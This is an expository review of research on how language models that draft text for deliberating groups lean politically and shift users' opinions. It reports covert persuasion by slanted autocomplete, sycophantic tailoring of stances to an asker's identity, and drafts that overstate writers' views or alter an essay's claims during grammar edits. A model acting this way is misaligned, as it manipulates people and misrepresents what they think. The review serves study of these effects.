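# Opinion shift toward a drafting model's views during AI-mediated deliberation

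## How models draft for groups, and the leanings they bring

Deliberation is discussion that aims at a joint decision. In citizens' assemblies, juries and tenants' meetings, people who disagree give each other reasons, take in new information and perhaps change their minds before they settle on an answer. In AI-mediated deliberation, a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) collects, words, summarises or reconciles the group's views, and the participants then accept, edit, rank or endorse what it wrote. A model in this role is called the drafting model, or drafter. If its texts favour one side of an issue, they could shift the participants' opinions toward that side, or at least shift the text they sign.

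The attraction of using a model is mostly scale. The political scientist James Fishkin argued that democracies want equal say, broad participation and careful thought, but that it is hard to have all three together. A referendum counts every vote equally and takes in millions of people, but nobody has to think the question through. A small, well-run assembly gives its members an equal voice and time to think, but leaves out almost everyone else. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask whether models could ease this "trilemma". They open with the public consultations that remade the American system for allocating donor kidneys. Patients and doctors praised those consultations, but they took 20 years, whereas a model can turn a group's written opinions into a candidate statement in seconds.

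Pollsters have faced a related problem for decades. An ordinary poll collects whatever opinions people already have. Fishkin's deliberative poll questions a representative sample, lets its members learn and argue, and then questions them again to show how their opinions changed. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) trace the development from these polls to language models and conclude that a collective will has no form independent of the procedure used to elicit it. If they are right, there is no true group view to check a drafter's text against, and one can only compare the text with what another procedure or drafter would have produced.

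### Four points of entry

In co-writing, a model suggests the next few words while a person is writing, and the writer accepts them or keeps typing. The model works only from the unfinished text, and any influence it has comes one phrase at a time.

The model can also write the whole opinion from a few keywords or survey answers, and the participant then approves or corrects the draft instead of composing one.

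Or the model talks the issue over with the participant before anyone writes anything down, answering questions, raising objections and supplying facts.

Finally, the model can draft the group statement, a text meant to express what the group can jointly accept. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does this by generating many candidate statements and picking one through a simulated election. The model receives everyone's opinions and has to select what to keep, soften or leave out.

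A single process can use a model at several of these points, and the effects can accumulate. The group statement is then drafted from opinions that a model has already tilted, and the second drafter cannot distinguish that tilt from the participants' own views.

### What can move, and what only seems to

Suppose five neighbours are deciding whether to close their street to cars during the school run. Each first marks their support from 0 to 10. One of them drives to work at eight and marks 3. A model then drafts his opinion, writing that he "would welcome a trial, provided residents keep access". This is more favourable than he feels, but it is polite and close enough, so he accepts it. When the group statement proposes a one-term trial, he rates his agreement with it at 7.

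His position is still 3. The text that carries his name reads more like a 6, and his endorsement, which is his rating of how far he agrees with that text, is 7. All three numbers are accurate. People endorse compromises they would not have chosen, so an organiser who looks only at the texts or only at the endorsements would overstate residents' support for closing the street.

The five neighbours' prior views, held before any contact with the model, are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. After deliberating with model A, their positions are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The average has risen from 5 to 6. This is an opinion shift, a change in reported positions from before to after. The gap between the extremes has also halved, from 8 points to 4. This is convergence, a fall in the spread of positions. Convergence and a change in the average can occur separately. The neighbours could have converged on their old average,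 or all moved up a point without getting any closer to one another.

Suppose that with model B the same neighbours would have finished at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. They would have converged just as much, but around an average of 4. The two-point difference between the final averages is drafter influence, the difference in outcome that comes from replacing one drafter with another, all else equal. Somebody watching only the session with model A would see five people talk and move closer together, as expected in deliberation, but couldn't tell how much of the upward movement came from the neighbours' arguments and how much from the drafting. Because the same people can't repeat the deliberation unaffected by the first session, researchers have to assign comparable groups to different drafters at random.

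A drafting model can also influence the agreed text without changing anyone's opinion. If model A proposes a permanent closure with exemptions, model B proposes a one-month trial, and the neighbours would sign either, then the choice of model decides the policy.

### Measuring a lean

Two drafters may produce different outcomes because they lean differently. A drafter's lean is the direction in which its text on an issue tends to differ from the views it was given, or from a balanced text. Most research measures lean relative to a balanced text, because this requires no participants.

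Earlier studies usually gave models political questionnaires, which don't resemble the writing help people ask for. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) therefore built the test in *IssueBench* from 1.77 million opening messages in real conversations with chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests with the issue removed, such as a request for a blog post or a rap. Combining every issue with every request in neutral, favourable and unfavourable wordings yields about 2.5 million prompts, of which the experiments used 636,000. Another model then rated each response on a five-step scale from purely favourable to purely unfavourable, with refusals counted separately. It misjudged how one-sided some texts were but almost never mistook a favourable text for an unfavourable one.

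Röttger and colleagues counted a model as having a default stance on an issue when at least half of its responses to the neutral wording fell in one category. All eight models they tested, which were state of the art in November 2024, had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those it usually took a side. Almost everyone would want it to take a side on some issues, such as domestic violence or the Holocaust. But it also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide Americans, while staying balanced on the ethics of abortion.

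An instruction usually overrides the default, but often incompletely. When told to write favourably, GPT-4o-mini did so consistently on 167 issues, and when told to write unfavourably, it did so on 197. On 77 of those 167 issues, it regularly added objections the user had not asked for. The more one-sidedly favourable the model was without instruction, the less often it produced a purely critical text when asked for one (a correlation of −0.65). This is probably the form of lean that matters most to someone whose opinion a model is writing, because the model states one participant's view cleanly and adds concessions to another's.

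Röttger and colleagues could compare the larger models with American voters on 20 of the issues, using answers from volunteers on a political quiz site. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models' positions were on average about 0.3 from those of Democratic voters and about 0.8 from those of Republican voters. Twenty issues and a self-selected sample are weak evidence for a general claim about party bias. The models also did not always match Democratic voters, who split almost evenly on the death penalty while all the models opposed it.

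The models were very similar, which is the most consequential result for group drafting. On a measure of divergence that runs from 0 (identical) to 1, the two least similar models scored 0.02 across all issues. The clearest exceptions concerned Chinese politics, where the Chinese model Qwen was milder than the rest. If every available drafter leans the same way by the same amount, swapping one for another changes very little. An experiment that compares only models will then show almost no drafter influence, even though all of them push their groups in one direction. Detecting a shared lean requires comparing the models with a human drafter or with the opinions participants submitted.

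### Models of 2026 differ more, and so do the tests

Models' leanings no longer seem as uniform as they were in 2024. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted IssueBench to the Swedish election of September 2026, testing six models in Swedish with 107 policy proposals and 77 of the benchmark's writing requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large had similar profiles. OpenAI's GPT Chat Latest mostly wrote balanced text, on 77 of the 107 proposals. xAI's Grok 4.3 differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, its texts averaged +1.2 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the other five models' texts averaged about zero.

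Part of the apparent stance in the Swedish data comes from models following the prompt. A "neutral" request could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already picks a side, and no model produced mostly opposing text on any proposal under the neutral wording. On average, the five models other than Grok wrote in favour of both a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), two proposals with opposing aims. The differences between models are more reliable than the absolute scores because all six received the same prompts, but Bruinsma and colleagues published before completing their planned human check of the automated labels.

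OpenAI's models looked the most balanced when writing Swedish essays, but the most one-sided in a Washington Post test from the same year. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that Grok's answers were the most widely spread, with 40% giving only left-leaning arguments, 33% only right-leaning ones and the rest mixed. The percentages are consistent with a set of about thirty questions, so a single answer would account for about three percentage points. Still, the contrast between the essay and newspaper results is a reason not to assume that a drafter has a single lean.

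*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) shows the same thing within one study. On a Swiss voter questionnaire, 66 models scored left of the centre of parliament. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and had them vote. The eight that answered often enough to analyse agreed most with centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 and Mistral on 8, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. This is also a lean, toward the status quo, that a left–right score would not detect. A group deciding about a particular street or budget is doing something closer to the referendum task than to the questionnaire, though a forced yes or no also differs from drafting a paragraph.

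Developers also run their own tests, which measure different things. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides and scored whether both sides got equally good help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. A model can score well on this test and still favour one side when a request doesn't name a side, which is the situation IssueBench tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence about the ones that do.

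### Balanced compared with what?

The conflicting scores reflect a disagreement about what counts as neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no neutral point exists. They reason that the midpoint between left and right is itself a moderate position, that declining to take part favours whichever side is already stronger, and that the ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that not everyone ranks first. They also describe technical obstacles. People select the training data and rate the answers, and a model that is balanced on average can still be slanted in the text a particular user receives.

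Fisher and colleagues think developers can still approximate neutrality, since it comes in degrees, and they list eight ways to do so, each with drawbacks. Several are poorly suited to group drafting. If the model refuses or changes the subject, the group gets no draft. Presenting every reasonable view works for a briefing paper, but a group statement has to say what the members can accept together, which means leaving things out. Labelling the slant of a text is compatible with drafting, and so is what they call neutrality through diversity, where people have access to several systems with different biases.

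A model's leanings are easier to assess when it drafts for a group than in the general case, because the participants have supplied their own views. A researcher can check whether the statement departs from those views, and in which direction, without first deciding where the political centre lies. Researchers may still disagree about how to weigh a majority against a minority, but that is a much smaller disagreement.

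### A lean that depends on who is asking

Several 2026 studies suggest that a model picks up a lean from the person it is writing for, in addition to any it already has.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) define ideological mimicry as a shift in the stance a model expresses toward the position that the user's message signals. They tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one condition they changed only the loaded words in a question, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The stance of the answers moved by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale toward the side whose vocabulary the question used. The change of words flipped which side the answer supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models.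 Building a political assumption into the question moved answers further, by 1.14 points, though some of that may be the model engaging with the assumption rather than changing its stance on the policy. Telling the model that the user was liberal or conservative also had a large effect, while the user's race, gender, age and education had hardly any.

Models' usual left lean can reverse when the person asking claims to be conservative. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 partisan survey questions to six models. When the asker gave no identity, the answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the items. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat moved the answers only about an eighth as far in the other direction,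 partly because they had less room to move. When asked to guess which answer an asker with no stated identity wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time. Some of the default lean may therefore come from fitting answers to an assumed asker.

It is unsettled which political side models accommodate more. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models shifted more when questions were framed from what is mostly the liberal side, and OpenAI likewise reported that emotionally charged liberal prompts pulled its models furthest from balance. Those tests varied the wording of the question, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel varied the asker's stated identity, and models may well respond differently to the two.

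The pattern also varies by company and by version. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which the user revealed their politics during small talk. On abortion, GPT adapted its position to each user, Google's Gemma refused everyone, and Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else. Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives but not liberals, while the older Grok 3 had accommodated both. But on climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same position.

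When a model helps one person write, mimicry could counteract its default lean by shifting the text toward what that person already thinks. Drafting for a group is harder to predict, because all three experiments gave the model one person to adapt to, while a group drafter reads opposed opinions in opposed vocabularies at the same time. It might average them, follow the majority, or take its terms from whoever wrote the most. The organiser's wording of the question is a cue the drafter receives in every session, regardless of who takes part.

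## Writing with a model's suggestions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied whether a writing assistant that favours one side of a debate changes only what people write, or also what they think afterwards. They had difficulty keeping the assistant on one side whatever the writer thought, because the model adapted to whoever was using it. Later research on co-writing mostly builds on their experiment.

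### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The 1,506 participants, all in the United States, saw a mock-up of a Reddit discussion page where someone had asked whether social media is good for society. They had to reply in at least five sentences. A control group of 507 wrote without help, 508 had an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that criticised it.

The assistant looked like the autocomplete in an email program. When a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the software sent the unfinished text to GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, and a continuation soon appeared in grey after the last word. Writers could accept it word by word with the tab key, request another or keep typing. The software also placed a hidden instruction before their text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. In early trials this worked until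 a writer argued strongly for the other side, and then the continuations supported the writer's view instead. Jakesch and colleagues therefore added another hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, which steered the model back to the assigned view each time.

To check the result, they paid 500 other people to label sentences as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. These judges found that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested took the intended side, compared with 62% when the writer had started the sentence and the model only finished it. An ordinary writing tool has no hidden instruction pulling it back to one side, so its lean probably matters most at the start of a text, before the writer has taken a position.

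After writing, all participants filled in an opinion survey. Its main question was whether social media is, overall, good for society. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask this right after the writing task because they might have led participants to guess what answer the researchers were looking for.

### The text moved further than the writers

In any given sentence, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good for society, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On a scale from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), each assistant moved the average post about 0.29 points toward its side. That is an effect size of d = 0.5 (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores).

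Opinions in the survey moved less than half as far. In the control group, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant. The effect sizes (d) were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. These effects are small, since with d = 0.2 the average person in the assisted group would stand at about the 58th percentile of the control group.

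The experiment also gives an unusually direct estimate of the drafter's influence, because both assistants ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions. The two effects add up to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between the two groups of users in the survey.

Participants' haste to finish doesn't seem to explain the whole shift. They earned $1.50 for a task of about six minutes, and those who wrote for less than 160 seconds produced the most slanted posts, 0.38 points from the control group. But people who spent four to six minutes still differed from it by 0.20 points. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and about 25% jointly with the model, and they accepted only 11.5% whole. About one in four took no suggestions. People seem to be less selective when a model gives them a finished paragraph. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions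 of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers edited such paragraphs only 23% of the time.

Few participants noticed the slant. Among those who agreed with the assistant's side, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed called the suggestions balanced, and only about 20% thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

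This lack of awareness is also the main argument against demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. When Jakesch and colleagues asked what the study was about, only about 14% of participants mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. People who don't know the hypothesis can't easily set out to confirm it. Participants may still have wanted their survey answers to match what they had just written, and the experiment cannot separate that wish from a real change of mind.

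A more serious gap is that Jakesch and colleagues did not record participants' views beforehand. They feared that people who had stated a position would feel bound to defend it, so they asked only at the end what participants had believed before. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, so the comparison with the control group doesn't need a baseline. But without a baseline, the experiment cannot show whether the assistant won over opponents, persuaded the undecided or kept supporters from having second thoughts.

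When asked about their earlier beliefs, the groups gave answers that differed by 14% of a standard deviation, toward the views of the assistant each had used. Participants may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, in which case asking people whether they have changed their minds will understate how much they did. Or the groups may have differed slightly by chance from the start, in which case the assistant did not cause all of the measured effect.

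### More issues, and a baseline

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), a team that overlapped with the earlier one, filled that gap in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and preregistered both, fixing their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes one experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long, that favoured testing. Others read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without further help. The survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics to hide its purpose. On a five-point scale, people who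 had received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the control group. They had also moved further towards it than the people who read the list.

The other experiment covered four issues: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Its 1,097 participants gave their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about one of the issues. The assistant, GPT-4, supplied suggestions that leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people with the assistant shifted toward the positions it suggested, while the control group's opinions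 did not change.

This is much better evidence of opinion shift. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured the same people's opinions before and after, on issues more divisive than social media, and the control group rules out a general drift in opinion. The size of the shift is harder to compare with the 2023 result. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2, a typical value for such a question, a half-point shift would be a d of about 0.4, roughly double what Jakesch and colleagues found. Newer models, longer suggestions or different topics could explain the difference.

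As Dolan describes the design, the suggestions on each topic leaned only one way, so the comparison is always between a slanted assistant and none. This measures the effect of adding the assistant, but not what would happen if an organiser swapped it for one with the opposite lean, which the 2023 experiment did measure.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that telling people about the bias would protect them, since warnings and corrections have worked against misinformation. In the four-issue experiment, they told some participants that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. The 1,097 participants were spread over at least four groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it should have detected a large one. The result also weakens the demand explanation, because if people had been adjusting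 their answers to suit the study, the warning should have changed those answers in one direction or the other by giving the clearest hint of what the researchers were studying.

Jakesch, Bhat and the Cornell information scientist Mor Naaman co-wrote both papers, which use the same basic set-up. A replication by an independent team would increase confidence in the findings more than another experiment from this group.

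### Did the suggestions simply contain good arguments?

The simplest explanation is that people read arguments they hadn't thought of and found them convincing. A neighbour can persuade people in the same way, and few would object to this in a deliberation unless all the arguments favoured one side.

The fixed list tested this idea. If the arguments alone caused the shift, reading them in a list should have moved people as much as meeting them while writing, but it moved them less. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people building the slanted views into their own text. But people read the list once, before they started, whereas the assistant kept offering new text that fitted the sentence in progress. The extra effect could come from longer and better-timed exposure to the same arguments rather than from writing them down.

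Jakesch and colleagues offer another reason to doubt that the suggestions influence writers only through argument. Persuasion by argument should build up as the arguments accumulate, but the posts in their experiment were slanted by about the same amount from the first sentence to the last. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a writer who pauses before or during the first sentence already has a suggestion to read. They also point out that most people didn't notice the suggestions' slant. That is consistent with persuasion by argument too, since someone can learn a true fact about cyberbullying without noticing that the facts on the other side were missing.

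### Believing what one has written

In two older psychological theories, people bring their attitudes into line with their behaviour. According to self-perception theory, people with no firm opinion work out what they think by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. Someone who has just written four sentences praising social media would infer that they like it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel discomfort when they act against their beliefs, and they relieve it by changing those beliefs.

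A large experiment without AI shows how writing alone can affect opinions. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the students faced an unwelcome proposal to raise their university's tuition fees. One group had to write arguments for it. A second group also wrote arguments for it, after the experimenter had stressed that they were free to refuse. A third group, equally free to refuse, wrote about other policies.

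Writing for the fee rise made students less hostile to it. On a nine-point scale, those who had freely agreed to argue for it scored 2.60 afterwards, against 2.14 for those who wrote about something else (d = 0.26). Measured as change from an earlier survey, the effect was 0.31. The students still opposed the rise, but a few minutes of writing had shifted their views about as much as the 2023 writing assistants shifted their users' views. Getting people to write for one side is enough to produce a shift of this size, even without a model. A slanted assistant also leads people to write partly for one side, though it doesn't ask them to.

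The same experiment conflicts with both theories in their usual form. Dissonance should be strongest when people feel they could have refused, because they then have no excuse for what they wrote. Self-perception theory also predicts more opinion change in that case, since behaviour under orders reveals little about what a person thinks. Students who were free to refuse did feel freer, but this made no difference to how much their opinions changed (d = −0.03). Discomfort did not explain the change either. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable than the others, but within that group the most uncomfortable were the least favourable to the fee rise afterwards.

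Dissonance is an especially poor explanation for opinion shift in co-writing. The students had to argue for something they disliked, whereas people with a writing assistant can reject anything they disagree with, and mostly do, so few of them have much to feel uncomfortable about.

Self-perception fits somewhat better, because people often accept suggestions that are close to their view but don't quite match it. If it is the explanation, people who accept no suggestions should shift little. But Dolan reports that the shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of assisted writers in the standardised-testing experiment who accepted none. These writers chose to accept none, so they may have differed from the rest to begin with. In the 2023 experiment, though, opponents of the assistant's side accepted fewer suggestions than supporters did. If that held here, opponents would have been overrepresented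 among those who accepted none, which would tend to hide a shift toward the assistant, not create one. Self-perception can explain this result only if suggestions change what people write even when they refuse them.

### Losing one's own train of thought

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and interviewed them straight afterwards. The interviewer played each writer a recording of their session, pausing whenever a suggestion appeared to ask what they had been thinking.

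Many participants said that when they paused to work out their next point, a suggestion appeared before they had found it, and they began judging the suggestion instead. "I'm not in my head thinking," one participant said. "I'm reading." If they broadly agreed with the text, they tended to keep it and add an example from their own lives. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because those problems are real.

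In what Bhat and colleagues call reactive writing, writers stop asking what they think about a topic and instead ask the easier question of whether a suggested sentence is acceptable. They can judge every suggestion honestly and still end up with a text they would never have planned. This also explains why participants felt in control. They could reject any sentence, even though they didn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

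Three of the 19 writers found the assistant mainly an intrusion, and one of them tried typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing. Some who disagreed with a suggestion wrote a rebuttal, which expressed their own position on a topic the model had introduced.

To see whether this happened on a larger scale, Bhat and colleagues analysed keystroke records from 1,291 sessions of the 2023 experiment. The analysis covers the same people, so it is not a replication. The researchers used language models to sort the suggestions and the writing into 20 topics. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of what its users wrote. Across all topics, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had nearly four times the odds of writing about it (odds ratio 3.97). For text they typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

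Assisted writers took on average 31% of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. Bhat and colleagues estimate that writers spent at least 37 to 42 of those 110 seconds reading and judging suggestions, beyond the time they would have paused anyway.

The odds ratios probably overstate the model's influence, because its suggestions continue the writer's text. Someone who has begun a sentence about addiction will be shown more about addiction, so the topics match partly because of what the writer had already written. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are stronger evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about harms, those with the favourable one wrote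 more about benefits, and both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

Interruption explains how a slanted set of ideas gets into the text, but not why the writer's opinion shifts the same way. That shift may come from biased scanning, one of three explanations Williams-Ceci mentioned to Dolan, alongside dissonance and self-perception. People who are asked for an opinion consult whatever considerations come to mind, and someone who has just spent four minutes on the harms of social media can easily think of harms. Biased scanning requires neither discomfort nor a feeling of free choice, so it is compatible with the results of Vaidis and colleagues. It also applies to people who read the suggestions and refused them.

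Interrupted thinking combined with biased scanning would also explain why warnings fail. Someone who learns that an assistant is biased can't simply discard what it wrote, as they could a false claim, because most of its points are reasonable. To correct for the bias, they would have to think up the points it left out. Williams-Ceci does not claim to have identified the mechanism, and her experiments were not designed to do so. Still, of the proposed explanations, this combination is contradicted by the least evidence. New arguments probably contribute too, and dissonance looks like the weakest explanation.

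### When nobody tells the assistant to take sides

Unlike most commercial assistants, all of these had instructions to be one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to test whether the effect was possible, and they expect most real products to be less consistently one-sided. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations under those conditions is not an estimate of how much an ordinary autocomplete shifts opinions in one sitting.

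Ordinary models can still change what a text says. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and those who relied heavily on a model took a neutral position 68.9% more often than those who had none. Models asked only to correct the grammar of existing essays on self-driving cars also shifted the essays' claims toward support for the cars. Different models changed the essays in similar ways. These findings are about texts, and the writers' own opinions could have stayed the same. In a deliberation, many neutral essays might lead an organiser to think people are less divided than they are.

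The clearest null result comes from suggestions that changed tone but not content. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws and had them chat online. In some conversations, one partner had a GPT-3 assistant that offered three rewordings of a message they had written before it was sent. One restated the other side's point, one acknowledged it as legitimate and one was more polite.

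Participants accepted a rewording two-thirds of the time. Their partners rated the conversation about four percentage points better than people in unassisted chats did, and became somewhat more willing to respect opponents in general. But neither partner shifted their opinion on gun laws any more than people in unassisted chats did. Argyle and colleagues also found from the messages that the rewordings hadn't changed which topics people discussed.

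Accepting a model's words, even often, does not automatically move people toward a position. Unlike in the other experiments, the rewordings favoured no side, and the writers had finished their own thought before the assistant offered one. Either difference could explain the result. It is unclear from this experiment which mattered, and views on guns may also be harder to shift than views on social media. A useful next experiment would offer slanted suggestions only after people had written down their own points. Science News reports that Naaman himself turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

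### How long it lasts

None of the co-writing experiments followed people beyond the session. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in theirs was probably short-lived. Argyle and colleagues did contact their participants again nearly three months later and found that the gains in mutual respect had disappeared, but that is little evidence about whether opinion shifts last. Regular use might make the shift last, since someone who writes with the same assistant every day is repeatedly exposed to the same bias, but no experiment has tested this.

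How much an opinion shift matters depends on when the group decides. If participants write their opinions with an assistant and vote an hour later, even a shift that fades by the next morning would have its full effect on the vote.

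## When the model writes a participant's opinion

A model can change the opinion a group receives from a participant without changing the participant's mind. The neighbour who marked 3 for closing the street and then approved a paragraph that reads like a 6 is invented, but researchers have measured such gaps on a large scale. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), by Paul Röttger and three colleagues, compares how people come across in their own words with how they come across when a model writes for them. IssueBench, which Röttger also led, used a balanced text as its point of comparison.

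### One opinion, two paragraphs

In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political propositions, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. The propositions came from a pool of 100, with equal numbers that suited the left and the right. For each one, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph on their behalf. The model received either the participant's rating, their reasons or their paragraph, which it had to improve or rewrite.

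The writers could edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the drafts, and the typical edit left about 96% of the text unchanged. When they chose which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone, they picked the model's in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the model's saved them no work.

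Another 10,017 people then read ten paragraphs each, without knowing that a model might have written any of them. They judged the text and its writer on 29 measures, from political position to likely income. The main comparison left out cases where writers preferred their own text, since they would presumably not have sent the model's. Including those cases gave similar results.

### Firmer opinions, more alike

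When readers saw the model's version, they rated the same people 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales. They also rated them as more optimistic and less angry, and rated the text 23.4 points more informative. The odds that readers placed them at a higher level of education were about five times as high.

A change of 4.5 points is small for one person, less than half a point on the neighbours' scale of 0 to 10. It matters more across a group, because most of the errors are toward greater extremity and so don't cancel out. But extremity is distance from the middle on either side, so if a model overstates both sides equally, the group's average stays the same and the organiser sees a deeper disagreement than the participants have.

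The model's paragraphs also made people seem more alike on 22 of the 29 measures. Writers whose own text sounded unsure (at the 10th percentile for confidence) gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence from the model, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. The drafts tend to remove information about who is unsure, which a group needs when it is looking for a compromise.

The choice of model made little difference. Across the 20 measures that used a 100-point scale, the average change was 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT, and no two models had clear effects in opposite directions on any measure. Comparing the models only with each other would miss a shared lean like this. All three models were current in June 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

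The material the model worked from mattered more. Giving it a list of reasons rather than only a rating barely reduced the average change, from 10.5 points to 10.2. The average change was 6.0 points when the model improved a full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one.

Even light editing can change a conclusion. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* includes an example from a 2021 student essay about self-driving cars. The student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. A Claude model told to correct the grammar changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps" from the second.

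The same paper reports that heavy users of a model wrote more neutral essays, which seems to conflict with the finding that models make people sound more extreme. The most likely explanation is that Röttger's team always gave the model some statement of the writer's position, and a model given a position argues clearly for it. In the essay experiment, people used the model however they liked, and many may never have told it what they thought. That experiment was also much smaller, with 100 participants, of whom 27 chose to rely heavily on the model. People without a firm opinion may have been the most likely to do so.

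### Warnings, instructions and selection

Most writers did not want a model to make them seem more extreme. On average, they rated the acceptability of this at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. Yet they approved drafts that did both. They may not have noticed the overstatement, or they may have tolerated it because the prose was clearer.

Röttger's team repeated the task with 669 new writers and showed some of them a pop-up warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the draft or preferred it to their own text. Warnings failed in the co-writing experiments too. A general warning doesn't identify which sentence is too extreme, and a writer who sees nothing wrong with the draft has no reason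 to think the warning applies to it.

The next study, with 769 writers, tried to reduce the overstatement in the drafts themselves. The models worked from lists of reasons, where the overstatement had been largest. Without correction, the drafts made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. One remedy was a 113-word instruction that described the problem and told the model to preserve the writer's stance. This lowered the overstatement to 6.2 points, a drop too small to rule out chance.

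The other remedy, reranking, worked better. The researchers used the readers' ratings from the main study to train two reward models, which score text. The first predicted how extreme readers would find a paragraph. The second used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme readers would find a paragraph the writer wrote alone. The drafting model then wrote several candidates, and the software chose the one with the smallest gap between the two predictions, penalizing overstatement more than understatement. This cut the overstatement to 3.4 points.

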